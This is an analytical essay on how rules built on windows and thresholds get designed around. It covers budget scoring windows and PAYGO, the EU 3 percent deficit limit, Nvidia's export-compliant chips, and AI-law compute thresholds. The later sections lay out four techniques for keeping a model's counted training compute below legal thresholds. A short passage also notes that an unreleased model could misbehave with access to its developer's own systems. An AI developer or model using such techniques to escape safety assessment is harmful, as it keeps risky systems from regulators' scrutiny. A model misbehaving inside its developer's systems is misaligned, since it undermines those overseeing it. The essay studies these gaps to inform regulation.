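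That condition held for much of the 1990s, when the economy grew steadily and Congress faced little pressure for large tax cuts or new spending. In 1998 the government ran its first surplus since the 1960s. A year later, Congress greatly increased "emergency" spending, much of which had little to do with emergencies. It then raised the spending caps to fit what it was already spending and set PAYGO aside case by case. It passed the 2001 tax cut while the PAYGO rules were still officially in force.

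The newer rules also seem to have had a limited effect. Graham's baseline covered only existing tax cuts, so the new ones in the 2025 act still had to fit within a limit, which probably helps explain why several of them are temporary. The parliamentarian also kept enforcing other parts of the Byrd rule. According to VerBruggen, she rejected a provision that would have overridden state AI regulations but allowed a version that made federal money conditional on states' compliance. Congress dropped the provision from the final law.

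VerBruggen proposes writing the current-law baseline and a ten-year maximum window into the Congressional Budget Act. He would also restore a Senate rule, in force from 2007 to 2015, that barred reconciliation bills from increasing deficits at all. A baseline fixed by statute would have made Graham's adjustment much harder to defend, but it wouldn't guarantee enforcement. PAYGO already has such a baseline, and OMB applied it in 2025 despite the administration's objections, but Congress then erased the resulting balances. Still, erasing them required help from the minority party, because a funding bill needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, whereas changing the baseline required no such help.

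## The length of the window

The ten-year window is a convention that a congressional majority could change, much as the Senate changed its baseline in 2025. Budget law sets no maximum length for it. Most of the design-arounds described so far work because costs stop counting on a particular day. A longer window looks like an obvious remedy, but some of the strongest support for one in 2017 came from senators who wanted tax cuts to last longer without offsets.

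### Auerbach's model

Alan Auerbach built a model to work out how long a budget window should be. *US Experience with Federal Budget Rules* (Auerbach, 2009) later summarized the model, in which competing parties run deficits while in power to commit money to their own priorities. A budget rule can restrain them by limiting the total deficits that new laws would cause over several years, in order to protect the people who would otherwise have to pay later.

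If the window is too short, the party in power can move costs beyond it. Promises of future pensions and health care are the largest example. Auerbach notes that none of the federal rules he studied counted these long-term commitments, so Congress could increase them greatly with little effect on the official figures.

A window can also be too long. Suppose a party cuts taxes by $10 billion a year for ten years and schedules a tax increase of the same size for the ten years after that. Over a 20-year window, the bill scores zero. But a later Congress may cancel the increase before it starts. If the increase takes effect, it falls on future taxpayers, whom the rule was supposed to protect. Either way, the party gets its tax cut now and full credit for a burden it has placed on others.

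Auerbach therefore favors gradually reducing the weight on later years over ignoring every year past a cutoff. Kysar quotes his conclusion that, under the best rule, this weight should fall "over and above normal discounting." The extra reduction reflects the two problems with a long window: future policies may never happen, and their costs fall on the people the rule protects. How fast the weights should fall depends on how stable governments are and how hard it is to change existing policies. For example, if each new government quickly undoes the last one's laws, a policy promised for year fifteen should count for very little.

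*Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control* also argues that a well-designed window would remove the incentive to use sunsets to get around budget limits. The 2003 tax cut illustrates that incentive. Republican leaders had limited its cost to $350 billion, summed over ten years, so a dollar of tax cuts counted the same toward the limit in year nine as in year one. Auerbach points out that the early dollar was worth more to the sponsors because it was larger relative to the economy and a later Congress was less likely to take it away. If the economy grows by 4 percent a year in dollar terms, a $10 billion tax cut in year ten is as large a share of it as a $7 billion cut in year one. The sponsors chose bigger cuts that ended early, and had considered an even bigger, shorter version.

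The incentive disappears if each year's costs count against the limit in proportion to how much the sponsors value that year. If they value a dollar of tax cuts in year nine at 60 cents, and it counts as 60 cents against the limit, they gain nothing by moving it to year one. This requires weights that match the sponsors' priorities, which may differ from one bill to the next. It also requires Congress to count the full cost of any renewal. If a renewal is scored at zero, as it was under the Senate's 2025 baseline, sponsors still have a reason to use a sunset whatever the weights are.

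### A sharp cutoff and declining weights

To see the difference in numbers, suppose each year counts 10 percent less than the year before and the counting never stops. Year n then has a weight of 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they add up to 10. A permanent tax cut of $10 billion a year therefore has a score of $100 billion, the same as with a ten-year cutoff. The 10 percent is only an illustration. (In his statistical work, Auerbach halved the weight each year, but he chose that rate because it fitted the data, not as a proposal for a budget rule.)

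| Tax cut | Ten-year cutoff | 20-year cutoff | Declining weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion a year, permanent | $100 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| The same, phased in over ten years | $55 billion | $155 billion | $65 billion |
| The same, starting in year 11 | $0 | $100 billion | $35 billion |
| $10 billion a year for ten years | $100 billion | $100 billion | $65 billion |
| $20 billion a year for five years | $100 billion | $100 billion | $82 billion |
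| $10 billion a year for ten years, then an equal tax increase for ten years | $100 billion | $0 | $42 billion |

With declining weights, sponsors can no longer get a score of zero by starting a tax cut in year eleven, and a phase-in lowers the score by 35 percent instead of 45 percent. They also get only partial credit for the promised tax increase in the last row, whereas the 20-year cutoff gives them full credit.

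Declining weights also make sunsets less attractive. With either cutoff, sponsors can replace a ten-year tax cut with a five-year one twice as large each year without changing the score. The weights would raise the score for that change from $65 billion to $82 billion. To keep it at $65 billion, sponsors would have to limit the five-year cut to about $16 billion a year.

Declining weights remove most of the gain from shifting a payment across the edge of the window. Moving a $3 billion fee from year eleven to year ten improves the score by $3 billion with a ten-year cutoff but by only $116 million with declining weights. However, sponsors would gain something by moving a payment between any two years, so Congress would still need a rule against timing shifts. Moving the same fee from year two to year one would improve the score by $300 million, although the government might really gain only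 a month's interest.

The results also depend heavily on how fast the weights fall. At 10 percent a year, 35 percent of the permanent cut's score comes from years after the tenth. That share is 60 percent at 5 percent a year and 11 percent at 20 percent a year. Whatever the rate, the estimators would have to forecast costs for many more years than they do now, even if errors in the most distant years mattered little.

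### The 2017 proposals for a longer window

In 2017 Republicans held 52 of the Senate's 100 seats and planned to pass a large tax bill through reconciliation. Under the Byrd rule, tax cuts without offsets would have to expire by the end of the window, as the Bush tax cuts had. Senator Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania proposed lengthening the window to 20 years (The Fiscal Times, *How Republicans Could Make a ‘Temporary’ Tax Cut Last for 20 Years*), and also mentioned 30.

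A $10 billion-a-year tax cut can last ten years under a ten-year window and 30 years under a 30-year one. Its score would rise from $100 billion to $300 billion, so the longer window would not hide the cost. But the limit on that score is set in the budget resolution, which the majority writes and can pass on its own, so the majority could allow $300 billion. For the 20 extra years, it would face only a limit that it could raise by itself, instead of the Byrd rule, which it could not waive.

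The Manhattan Institute calls reconciliation the one situation in which a longer window discourages restraint. In other settings, a longer window makes Congress comply with a budget limit for more years.

Supporters gave economic reasons. Toomey told The Washington Times (2017) that many business decisions depend on forecasts beyond ten years, and Senator Pat Roberts said people wanted stability and predictability. According to another Washington Times report (2017), White House budget director Mick Mulvaney said the administration was exploring a look "a little further out," especially for changes in mandatory spending. In June, Orrin Hatch, chair of the Senate Finance Committee, called ten years "problematic" and said he would like a longer period (Goddard 2017, quoting Bloomberg).

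A company planning a factory benefits from knowing its tax rate for 20 years, but Congress could have given it the same certainty by offsetting the later costs.

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Long-Term Budget Should Be Used to Strengthen Fiscal Responsibility, Not Avoid It* supports long-term budgeting in general but concludes that this proposal appeared intended to add to the debt. Ed Lorenzen, an adviser at the committee, told Accounting Today that the plan was "a pretty blatant gimmick" and that Congress had once used a seven-year window but never one longer than ten years.

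The plan would also have helped corporate tax cuts less than it seemed. The Tax Foundation explains that a temporary cut in the corporate rate can keep reducing revenue after it ends, because companies move profits into the low-rate years and report less afterward. Those later losses would violate the Byrd rule if they fell outside the window, so a corporate rate cut would have to expire well before the window closed.

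Congress did not adopt the idea. The budget resolution the Senate debated in October 2017 set levels only through fiscal 2027 (Congressional Record, 2017). According to the National Taxpayers Union, the final resolution allowed $1.5 trillion in tax cuts over ten years.

A longer window would have loosened the Byrd rule because its ban on new deficits begins when scoring ends. Congress could separate the two dates by counting costs for 30 years but still banning new deficits from year eleven. Sponsors would then have to show more of a tax cut's cost without gaining extra years in which to borrow for it.

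### Returns that arrive after the window

A ten-year window also leaves out benefits. Sarin argues that it discourages spending on children, because they won't be working and adding to the economy within ten years. She says a neutral process can still favor small government if it counts a program's cost but not its return, though she does not blame the scorekeepers, who follow rules set by Congress.

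Suppose the government spends $10,000 on a four-year-old's preschool, and as a result she pays an extra $750 a year in taxes from age 22 through 61, or $30,000 in all.

| Method | Extra taxes counted against the $10,000 cost |
|---|---|
| Ten-year window | $0 |
| 20-year window | $1,500 |
| 30-year window | $9,000 |
| Declining weights, 10 percent a year | $1,100 |
| Lifetime present value at 3 percent | $10,500 |
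| Lifetime present value at 5 percent | $5,600 |

Even within a 30-year window, the program returns less than it cost. Over the child's working life, it slightly more than pays for itself at a discount rate of 3 percent but falls well short at 5 percent.

Sarin makes a similar complaint about tax enforcement, her main example of long-term effects that scorekeepers neglect. The tax agency pays new auditors from the day it hires them, but they need training and their cases can take years. Unlike preschool, enforcement can bring in some of its revenue within ten years, so a modest extension of the window would improve its score more.

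Declining weights would do little to improve preschool's score, but neither of Auerbach's reasons for them fits this case well. He discounts a future tax increase because a later Congress may cancel it, but a later Congress can't undo a child's preschool attendance. He also wants to avoid crediting burdens on future taxpayers, but a return on preschool would leave them better off. The remaining reason to give the return less weight is that nobody knows how large it will be.

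The main reply to Sarin is that projections become more speculative the further out they go. Brookings (2016) accepts that a ten-year window leaves out later fiscal effects, but says that some limit is necessary in practice for this reason. Robert McClelland defends the ten-year window on the same ground and gives confidence ranges for the whole federal deficit. But the deficit depends on every recession and other change in the economy, so those ranges don't measure how uncertain the effect of one preschool program is. Researchers might estimate that effect fairly well by following children who attended similar programs in the past.

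A stronger objection is that sponsors of almost any bill can claim distant returns. Toomey said that a longer time frame, combined with tax reform, would help bring about "a robust economic revival," which is also an argument that the usual window misses a policy's benefits. If Congress let expected returns from year 25 offset spending today, supporters of tax cuts and of preschool would both have a reason to promote the most optimistic study they could find. If the returns never came, the government would already have borrowed the money.

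Congress could avoid much of this problem by publishing long-term estimates without counting them toward a budget limit. An estimate that is too uncertain to justify borrowing can still help legislators choose between two programs that cost the same. Publishing these estimates would meet much of Sarin's request, since she wants scorekeepers to measure a wider range of costs and benefits, including effects on child poverty that a revenue estimate would miss however long the window. It would not help a program whose sponsors can't find offsets for its early costs.

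### Fixed and moving end dates

A window can end on a fixed date or move forward each year. Congress has tried both.

In 1985, Congress set annual deficit targets that were supposed to reach zero in fiscal 1991. In 1987, it moved the zero target to 1993. A recession that began in the summer of 1990 reduced tax revenue and left the deficit far above its target, and Congress dropped the targets that fall.

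The targets were fixed in dollars and made no allowance for recessions, so Congress could meet them in a bad year only by raising taxes or cutting spending, which would tend to make a recession worse. Auerbach found signs of that pattern in the laws of the period, but he had only nine half-year observations and the result was not statistically significant. He has considered a more flexible approach that replaces absolute limits on each year's deficit with shadow prices, which are notional charges that count a deficit against the government without forbidding it.

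The PAYGO rules that replaced the targets in 1990 also had a fixed end date at first. They required Congress to offset new costs in each year through fiscal 1995. A permanent $10 billion-a-year tax cut passed in fiscal 1991 therefore needed $50 billion in offsets, but the same cut passed in fiscal 1994 would have needed only $20 billion. CBO director Robert Reischauer described this weakness to Congress in 1993. That year, Congress moved the end date to 1998, which restored the longer period but still left the end date fixed. Congress did not adopt a five-year window that moved forward each year until 1997. By about 1999 it had largely stopped following the rules, so there was little time to see the effects of the change.

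Under a moving window, a bill needs the same number of years of offsets whenever it passes. But because the window's edge also moves, sponsors can shift payments across it repeatedly, as Congress did with corporate tax payments for 2012, then 2013, then 2014. With a fixed end date, Congress could have done this only once.

A deadline that moves forward each year causes more trouble when a rule limits the total projected deficit instead of the cost of new laws. Suppose a government must always have a plan to balance its budget within five years. It can schedule a large tax increase for the fifth year, then cancel it a year later and schedule another for the new fifth year. It would meet the rule every year without ever raising the tax. With a fixed deadline, the government would eventually have to raise the tax, miss the target or openly change the date, as Congress did in 1987.

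PAYGO offers some protection against this. Its baseline includes scheduled tax increases and spending cuts, so sponsors who cancel one have to find an offset. They nearly always did so when they postponed Medicare's cuts to doctors' pay for a year.

PAYGO applies only to new laws, so if health costs rise faster than expected or an aging population claims more benefits, the deficit can grow for years without anyone breaking the rule. Auerbach notes that when Congress gave up its overall deficit targets in 1990, it also gave up the only mechanism that would have required it to respond.

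## Numerical thresholds in deficit rules, chip controls and AI laws

A threshold is a number at which legal duties change sharply. People gain by bringing a measured amount just below that number, whereas sponsors facing a budget window gain by moving a cost to another year.

Suppose an AI law requires $2 million of safety testing for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer that planned to exceed this threshold by 5 percent can avoid the $2 million by training for slightly less time. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a formula in which a model's prediction error is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is its training compute. By that formula, the shorter training raises the error by 0.7 percent. A developer that planned to use ten times the threshold would have to accept 41 percent more error to avoid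 the tests, and would probably pay for them instead.

A threshold therefore mostly tempts people who are close to it. If the cost of the duties grew in proportion to compute, the temptation would be weaker, because a 5 percent cut in compute would save only 5 percent of the cost.

### The European Union's 3 percent limit

European Union rules limit each member's yearly government deficit to 3 percent of GDP and its debt to 60 percent. Governments have worried more about the deficit limit because breaking it damages their reputation more.

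A government can borrow without adding to its official deficit. Suppose it runs a deficit of €9 billion and borrows another €3 billion to buy shares in a state railway. Its debt rises by €12 billion, but the deficit stays at €9 billion because the shares count as an asset. If the railway spends the money on covering its usual losses, the purchase was really a subsidy and belonged in the deficit, but outsiders have trouble checking this. Economists call the €3 billion gap a stock-flow adjustment:

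adjustment = change in debt − deficit

Many adjustments happen for innocent reasons. Exchange rates move, payments arrive late, and some governments buy assets that hold their value. By 2003, Finland's debt was 64 percent of GDP higher than its past deficits implied, partly because it had invested its surpluses instead of repaying debt.

Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, reasoned that if governments were using adjustments to hide borrowing, large adjustments would go with low reported deficits, but only once there was a limit to avoid. Innocent adjustments would not produce this pattern. They used data from 1980 to 2003 on the 15 countries that were then EU members, and treated 1998 as the year the limit began to bind. The correlation between adjustments and deficits was −0.03 before 1998 and −0.53 afterward.

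A simple correlation can reflect lasting differences between countries or the business cycle, so von Hagen and Wolff also ran regressions that controlled for both. From 1998 on, each additional 1 percent of GDP in adjustments was associated with a reported deficit about 0.25 percent of GDP lower (standard error 0.08). The estimate ranged from 0.18 to 0.40 when they left out particular countries or the 1980s.

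They then separated out the governments with the most reason to hide borrowing, those whose debt they expected to rise by more than 3 percent of GDP in a year. The estimate for this group was 0.62, with a larger standard error of 0.29. Other governments showed no clear change after 1998. Cutting the deficit hurts most when the economy is weak, and the link was also especially strong for the part of the deficit that comes from a weak economy.

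This is good evidence that governments moved borrowing outside the measured deficit, but it isn't conclusive. The second period covers only six years, and other things changed around 1998, including the launch of the euro. However, it's not obvious why those changes would affect only the governments for which the limit was a problem.

Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026), in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, show that researchers often calculate stock-flow adjustments in a way that leaves part of the deficit in them, so large adjustments appear alongside large deficits even if governments hide nothing. When Alves and colleagues measured the adjustments correctly for all 27 current EU members from 1995 to 2024, the correlation with the budget balance shrank from −0.77 to −0.13. This criticism does not refute von Hagen and Wolff, who subtracted the full deficit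 and found a link in the opposite direction. But the 1995–2024 data show no sign of that link, so von Hagen and Wolff's result may describe only the first years of the limit.

Another way to detect a response to a threshold is to look for bunching, which is an unusual number of cases close to it. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, studied EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017. They estimated deficits without the 3 percent limit from cases not subject to it, giving more weight to those that most resembled the cases that were. The limit placed an additional 20 percent or so of the sample in the range around 3 percent. More than four-fifths of these extra cases would otherwise have been larger deficits. On average, the limit improved reported budget balances by 1.5 percent of GDP.

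We cannot tell from bunching how a government reached the limit, because one that cut its spending and one that bought shares in a loss-making railway look the same in the deficit figures. Some of the 1.5 percent may therefore be borrowing that governments moved elsewhere. Von Hagen and Wolff could look for such borrowing because statisticians measured debt as well as deficits.

### The numbers in AI law

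The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider, usually the developer, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

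The EU amended the act in May 2026. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) describes the main change as a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products. The compute threshold was still in force in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A 2023 US executive order set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government, but a later administration revoked the order.

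California and New York adopted the higher figure of 10²⁶ training operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model above that threshold and adds duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally measured a developer's size by whether it had spent more than $100 million on compute. Legislators agreed to replace this with a $500 million revenue test like California's, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

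A revenue test gives a developer a second threshold to stay below, but a company cannot easily reduce its revenue without losing money. Counting affiliates' revenue also makes it harder to avoid the test by splitting the company.

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would remove both states' tests. After Congress dropped a preemption provision from the 2025 tax act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a court, not an executive order, can set a state law aside.

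Many more models exceed the lower compute threshold than the higher one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶.

### Four ways around a compute threshold

Compute thresholds are based on the observation that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Pistillo and Villalobos analyze four techniques that weaken this link or exploit gaps in how compute is counted. All four have ordinary uses, so a developer that adopts one isn't necessarily avoiding a law.

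Fine-tuning is further training on selected data after the main training run, called pre-training. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.4 × 10²⁵ is above a 10²⁵ threshold, but each stage is below it, so a law that counts the stages separately would not cover the model. The developer saves no compute and benefits only from how the law counts it. The 2023 US order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, but the EU counts it.

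Ordinary fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15 percent of pre-training compute. They base this cutoff on their formula, in which 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's error by 2 percent, the smallest improvement they consider statistically detectable.

A developer can also reuse an existing model. In distillation, the most familiar method, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher." Two related methods use trained models to speed up the training of new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to 90 percent, though one of their examples shows a saving of only 60 percent. Some of their evidence concerns how much smaller the student is than its teacher, not how much compute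 its training saved.

Reuse would be most valuable to a developer that trained a teacher above the threshold, never released it and sold only the student. It's unclear whether this would work in the EU. *Beyond Training* describes exemptions in the AI Act for models that companies use internally, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that models never released to the public may still fall under the act.

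Model expansion means adding new, untrained parts to a trained model and then training the larger version. The larger model learns faster because some of it already works. The method is estimated to reduce the operations needed for training by 20 to 76 percent, depending on how the model is expanded. At the top of that range, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁵ operations with 2.4 × 10²⁴.

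The fourth technique shifts compute from training to use. A model can often give better answers by using more compute per request, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about 99 percent of training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that the saving could be 99.9 percent or more, but at a much higher cost per request.

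By this rule of thumb, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, would normally use about 10¹¹ operations per request. If the developer raises this by a factor of 1,000, to 10¹⁴, the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the threshold, but the law still counts only the 10²⁴ operations used in training.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the expense of each request may discourage developers from doing this. The same rule of thumb can be used to estimate when it would. The normal number of operations per request grows with the square root of training compute, so the larger model would use about 10¹² per request.

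| | Smaller model, more compute per request | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Each request | 10¹⁴ operations | 10¹² operations |
| Total after a billion requests | 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Total after a trillion requests | About 10²⁶ operations | About 10²⁶ operations |

The two models use the same total compute after a trillion requests, which a service handling a billion requests a day would reach in just under three years. Avoiding the threshold this way would therefore be a poor choice for a very popular chatbot, but it would save compute for a specialized tool with few users. Some specialized tools, such as those for finding security flaws, could still be dangerous.

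The savings differ greatly, and so does the way EU law treats them:

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Does the EU count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None, since the compute only moves to a later stage | Yes |
| Reuse of models | Up to about 90 percent | Partly |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76 percent | It counts both stages of training, but makes no adjustment for the saving |
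| More compute per request | About 99 percent, or more in mathematics and coding | No |

These figures are rough because most of the experiments were not designed to measure such savings. The savings from different techniques also don't necessarily multiply. For example, a student model trained with a tenth of the usual compute may gain less from extra compute per request than an ordinary model.

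### Chips built to fit export limits

The clearest documented case of designing around a technical threshold in AI involves a chip supplier, not a model developer. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was the ability to exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which matters because developers train large models on many connected chips.

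Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The company said that the chip met the government's test and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. It later modified its newer H100 chip in a similar way to make the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model.

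In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange condition, so a chip with a score of 4,800 needed a license whatever its connection speed. It also limited performance relative to a chip's area, which made it harder to get around the rule by using many small chips. Both of Nvidia's modified chips now needed licenses.

One of the new controls began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. That was about 15 percent of the H100's score, but the H20 could read data from memory faster than the H100. Memory speed matters a lot when people use a model, so the H20 was better suited to running models than one would expect from its score. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China too, but later that year it began to allow sales.

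There is strong evidence that Nvidia designed the A800 mainly to be exportable, since the chip had no technical advantage over the A100. Nvidia was open about this, and nothing about the design suggests that it broke the rules. As with the corporate tax installments, each revision of the rule led to a new design that fit the revised rule.

An AI developer has less to gain from staying below a threshold than Nvidia did. Nvidia could lose an entire market if its chip scored too high, while a developer that crosses 10²⁵ operations can still sell its model if it runs the required tests and meets its other duties. The Commerce Department could check a chip's published specifications, but outsiders often can't tell how much compute was used to train a model.

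### Whether any developer has stayed below on purpose

There seems to be no public evidence that a developer has kept a model below a legal compute threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that the EU threshold gives providers an incentive to do so without making their models less dangerous. Her argument is a prediction, and Pistillo and Villalobos also describe only what developers could do.

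The threshold hasn't stopped leading developers from training models above it. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024, months after the AI Act became law. Staying below the threshold would soon put companies that train the most capable models at a disadvantage. Heim and Koessler (2024) report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the compute used for training had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that stopped at 10²⁵ while its rivals kept growing from there would have a sixteenth of their compute after two years.

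Any avoidance is therefore more likely among smaller developers, for whom the duties cost more relative to their budgets. But these developers also have other reasons to use less compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing time costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. OpenAI's o1 relies on extra compute during use, which could improve the product whether or not any law counted that compute.

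Low training compute alone is weak evidence that a developer was trying to stay under a threshold. By a standard estimate, DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a third of the EU threshold. But DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and strong reasons to save money, and a developer that only wanted to avoid the threshold could have used three times as much compute.

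Nobody seems to have published a bunching study of AI models either. Such a study would compare the number of models just below 10²⁵ operations with the number just above, before and after the duties took effect. It would be hard to do well because only about 30 models were above the threshold in April 2025, and because developers often do not publish their compute, so the figures are outsiders' estimates. A 20 percent error could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

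A developer trying to avoid the law also has little reason to publish an accurate figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no independent technical system checks whether reported compute is correct or whether developers have avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting up their training. The lack of evidence of avoidance is therefore only a weak reason to think it is rare.

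Even a clear cluster of models just below 10²⁵ would not show whether developers had only avoided the rule or had also reduced risk, and the bunching of deficits left a similar question open. Some developers might have settled for less capable models, which would be less risky, roughly as the rule intends. A researcher would also need to test what the models can do. If models just below the threshold were unusually capable for their training compute, and this began only when the duties took effect, avoidance would be a plausible explanation. But faster progress in training methods could produce much the same result.

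### The case for a crude first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds because they are used only to select models for a closer look. Regulators can calculate or estimate compute before training begins, at little cost. Companies that rent out computing power can help check the figure without seeing how a model works. The threshold also spares most small developers, because large amounts of compute are expensive.

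They consider the measure hard to game, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods usually gets a less capable model. A test score is easier to manipulate, since the developer might lower the model's score on one test without making it much less capable overall.

The argument is sound as long as methods stay the same, but the techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos describe change them. Heim and Koessler treat better methods as gradual progress rather than active circumvention, and suggest that regulators update the threshold as methods improve. Updating the threshold is a reasonable response to improvements that spread across the industry, but a less convincing one to increases in the compute used to run a model, which a developer can raise a thousandfold for one product without training a new model.

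Thresholds also differ in what happens when they are crossed. The EU deficit limit is the standard that governments must meet. Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to trigger tests that determine which safety measures a model needs. A developer whose model is harmless can show this in the tests, so a threshold that catches too many models mainly wastes money. Missing a dangerous model does more harm, because that model may never be tested.

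The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years for AI chips, so a fixed threshold catches more small developers over time, including many whose models pose little danger. That is a reason to raise the threshold. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute. Heim and Koessler leave open which way the threshold should move.

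Unlike the EU, they would count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning adds little to the total and developers repeat it many times for different versions of a model. In most cases they know of, fine-tuning used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure was 14 percent. But they accept that fine-tuning and other changes after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

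The EU's broader count cannot capture most of that benefit because it measures compute, not improvement. A developer that gets a tenfold benefit from 1 percent more compute raises its count by only 1 percent. The broader count would still catch the developer in the earlier example, which split its training into two large stages. Counting fine-tuning only above 15 percent, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, would also catch that developer and would spare those that do less fine-tuning the paperwork, but it would give developers a new threshold to stay below.

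### The EU's safeguards

The AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used in training, including fine-tuning and the creation of artificial training data. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission similarly counts the original model's compute when it decides whether a smaller, distilled version is a general-purpose model. Applying the same approach to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would remove most of the benefit of selling a distilled model while hiding the original.

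A separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company takes on a provider's duties if its changes use more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute of a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

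This rule keeps thousands of small modifications out of the system, but it also means a company could add 30 percent more compute without becoming a provider. That is twice the 15 percent at which Pistillo and Villalobos expect a detectable improvement. But the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission can still consider whether the changes made the model significantly more capable or risky.

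The most important safeguard is that the threshold isn't decisive. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption that it poses such a risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves. Of these safeguards, only designation can now cover a small model made powerful by heavy compute during use.

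Drafters could exempt their own bills from the 1987 rule on timing shifts. But under the AI Act, a regulator, the Commission, decides whether a model below the threshold needs closer attention, so a developer can't be sure that staying just below it will avoid scrutiny. This also leaves developers acting in good faith less certain of their duties, and a court might later reject the Commission's judgment.

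Designation also depends on the Commission finding out about the model. It can ask most providers of general-purpose models for their technical documentation, even below 10²⁵ operations. But the act exempts many open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk, so the Commission may have to learn of that risk by other means before it can demand the documents.

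## When AI models are assessed and how far ahead the assessment looks

Compute thresholds determine which models a law covers. How well anyone examines those models then depends on what event triggers an assessment, how much time testers get, and how far ahead the conclusion applies. Sponsors of budget bills mostly exploit the last of these, since they can't avoid a CBO score by labeling a bill a preview. AI developers have some control over all three.

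When timing weakens an assessment, the developer may have chosen the date to avoid scrutiny (intent), or chosen it for commercial or practical reasons and received lighter scrutiny as a side effect (convenience). In some cases, the evidence shows only that a rule leaves room for delay.

### Release and internal use

Laws mostly tie assessment to a model's release. The rules are looser for models that only the developer's staff use, though the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers some of those too.

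| Rule | Trigger for a released model | Trigger for a model used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deployment, by which time the developer must publish a report on the model | Summaries of any risk assessments go to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the market | Disputed |
| Anthropic's policy | Release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has analyzed in public | 30 days after the company determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those of any it has analyzed in public |

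Internal use matters because a model can help build its successor, or misbehave with access to the developer's own systems, months before any customer sees it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Leaving such models out can also distort estimates of progress. The commentator Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that one estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times when it includes recent internal models.

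Anthropic's 30 days start when the company reaches its determination, not when staff begin using the model, so a slow determination would postpone the analysis. Improving a model in many small steps would not help a developer much, because the policy compares each version with the models already analyzed, not with the previous version. Developers have ordinary reasons to use a model internally first, such as finding its faults. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has delayed a determination to gain time, so this case does not establish either intent or convenience.

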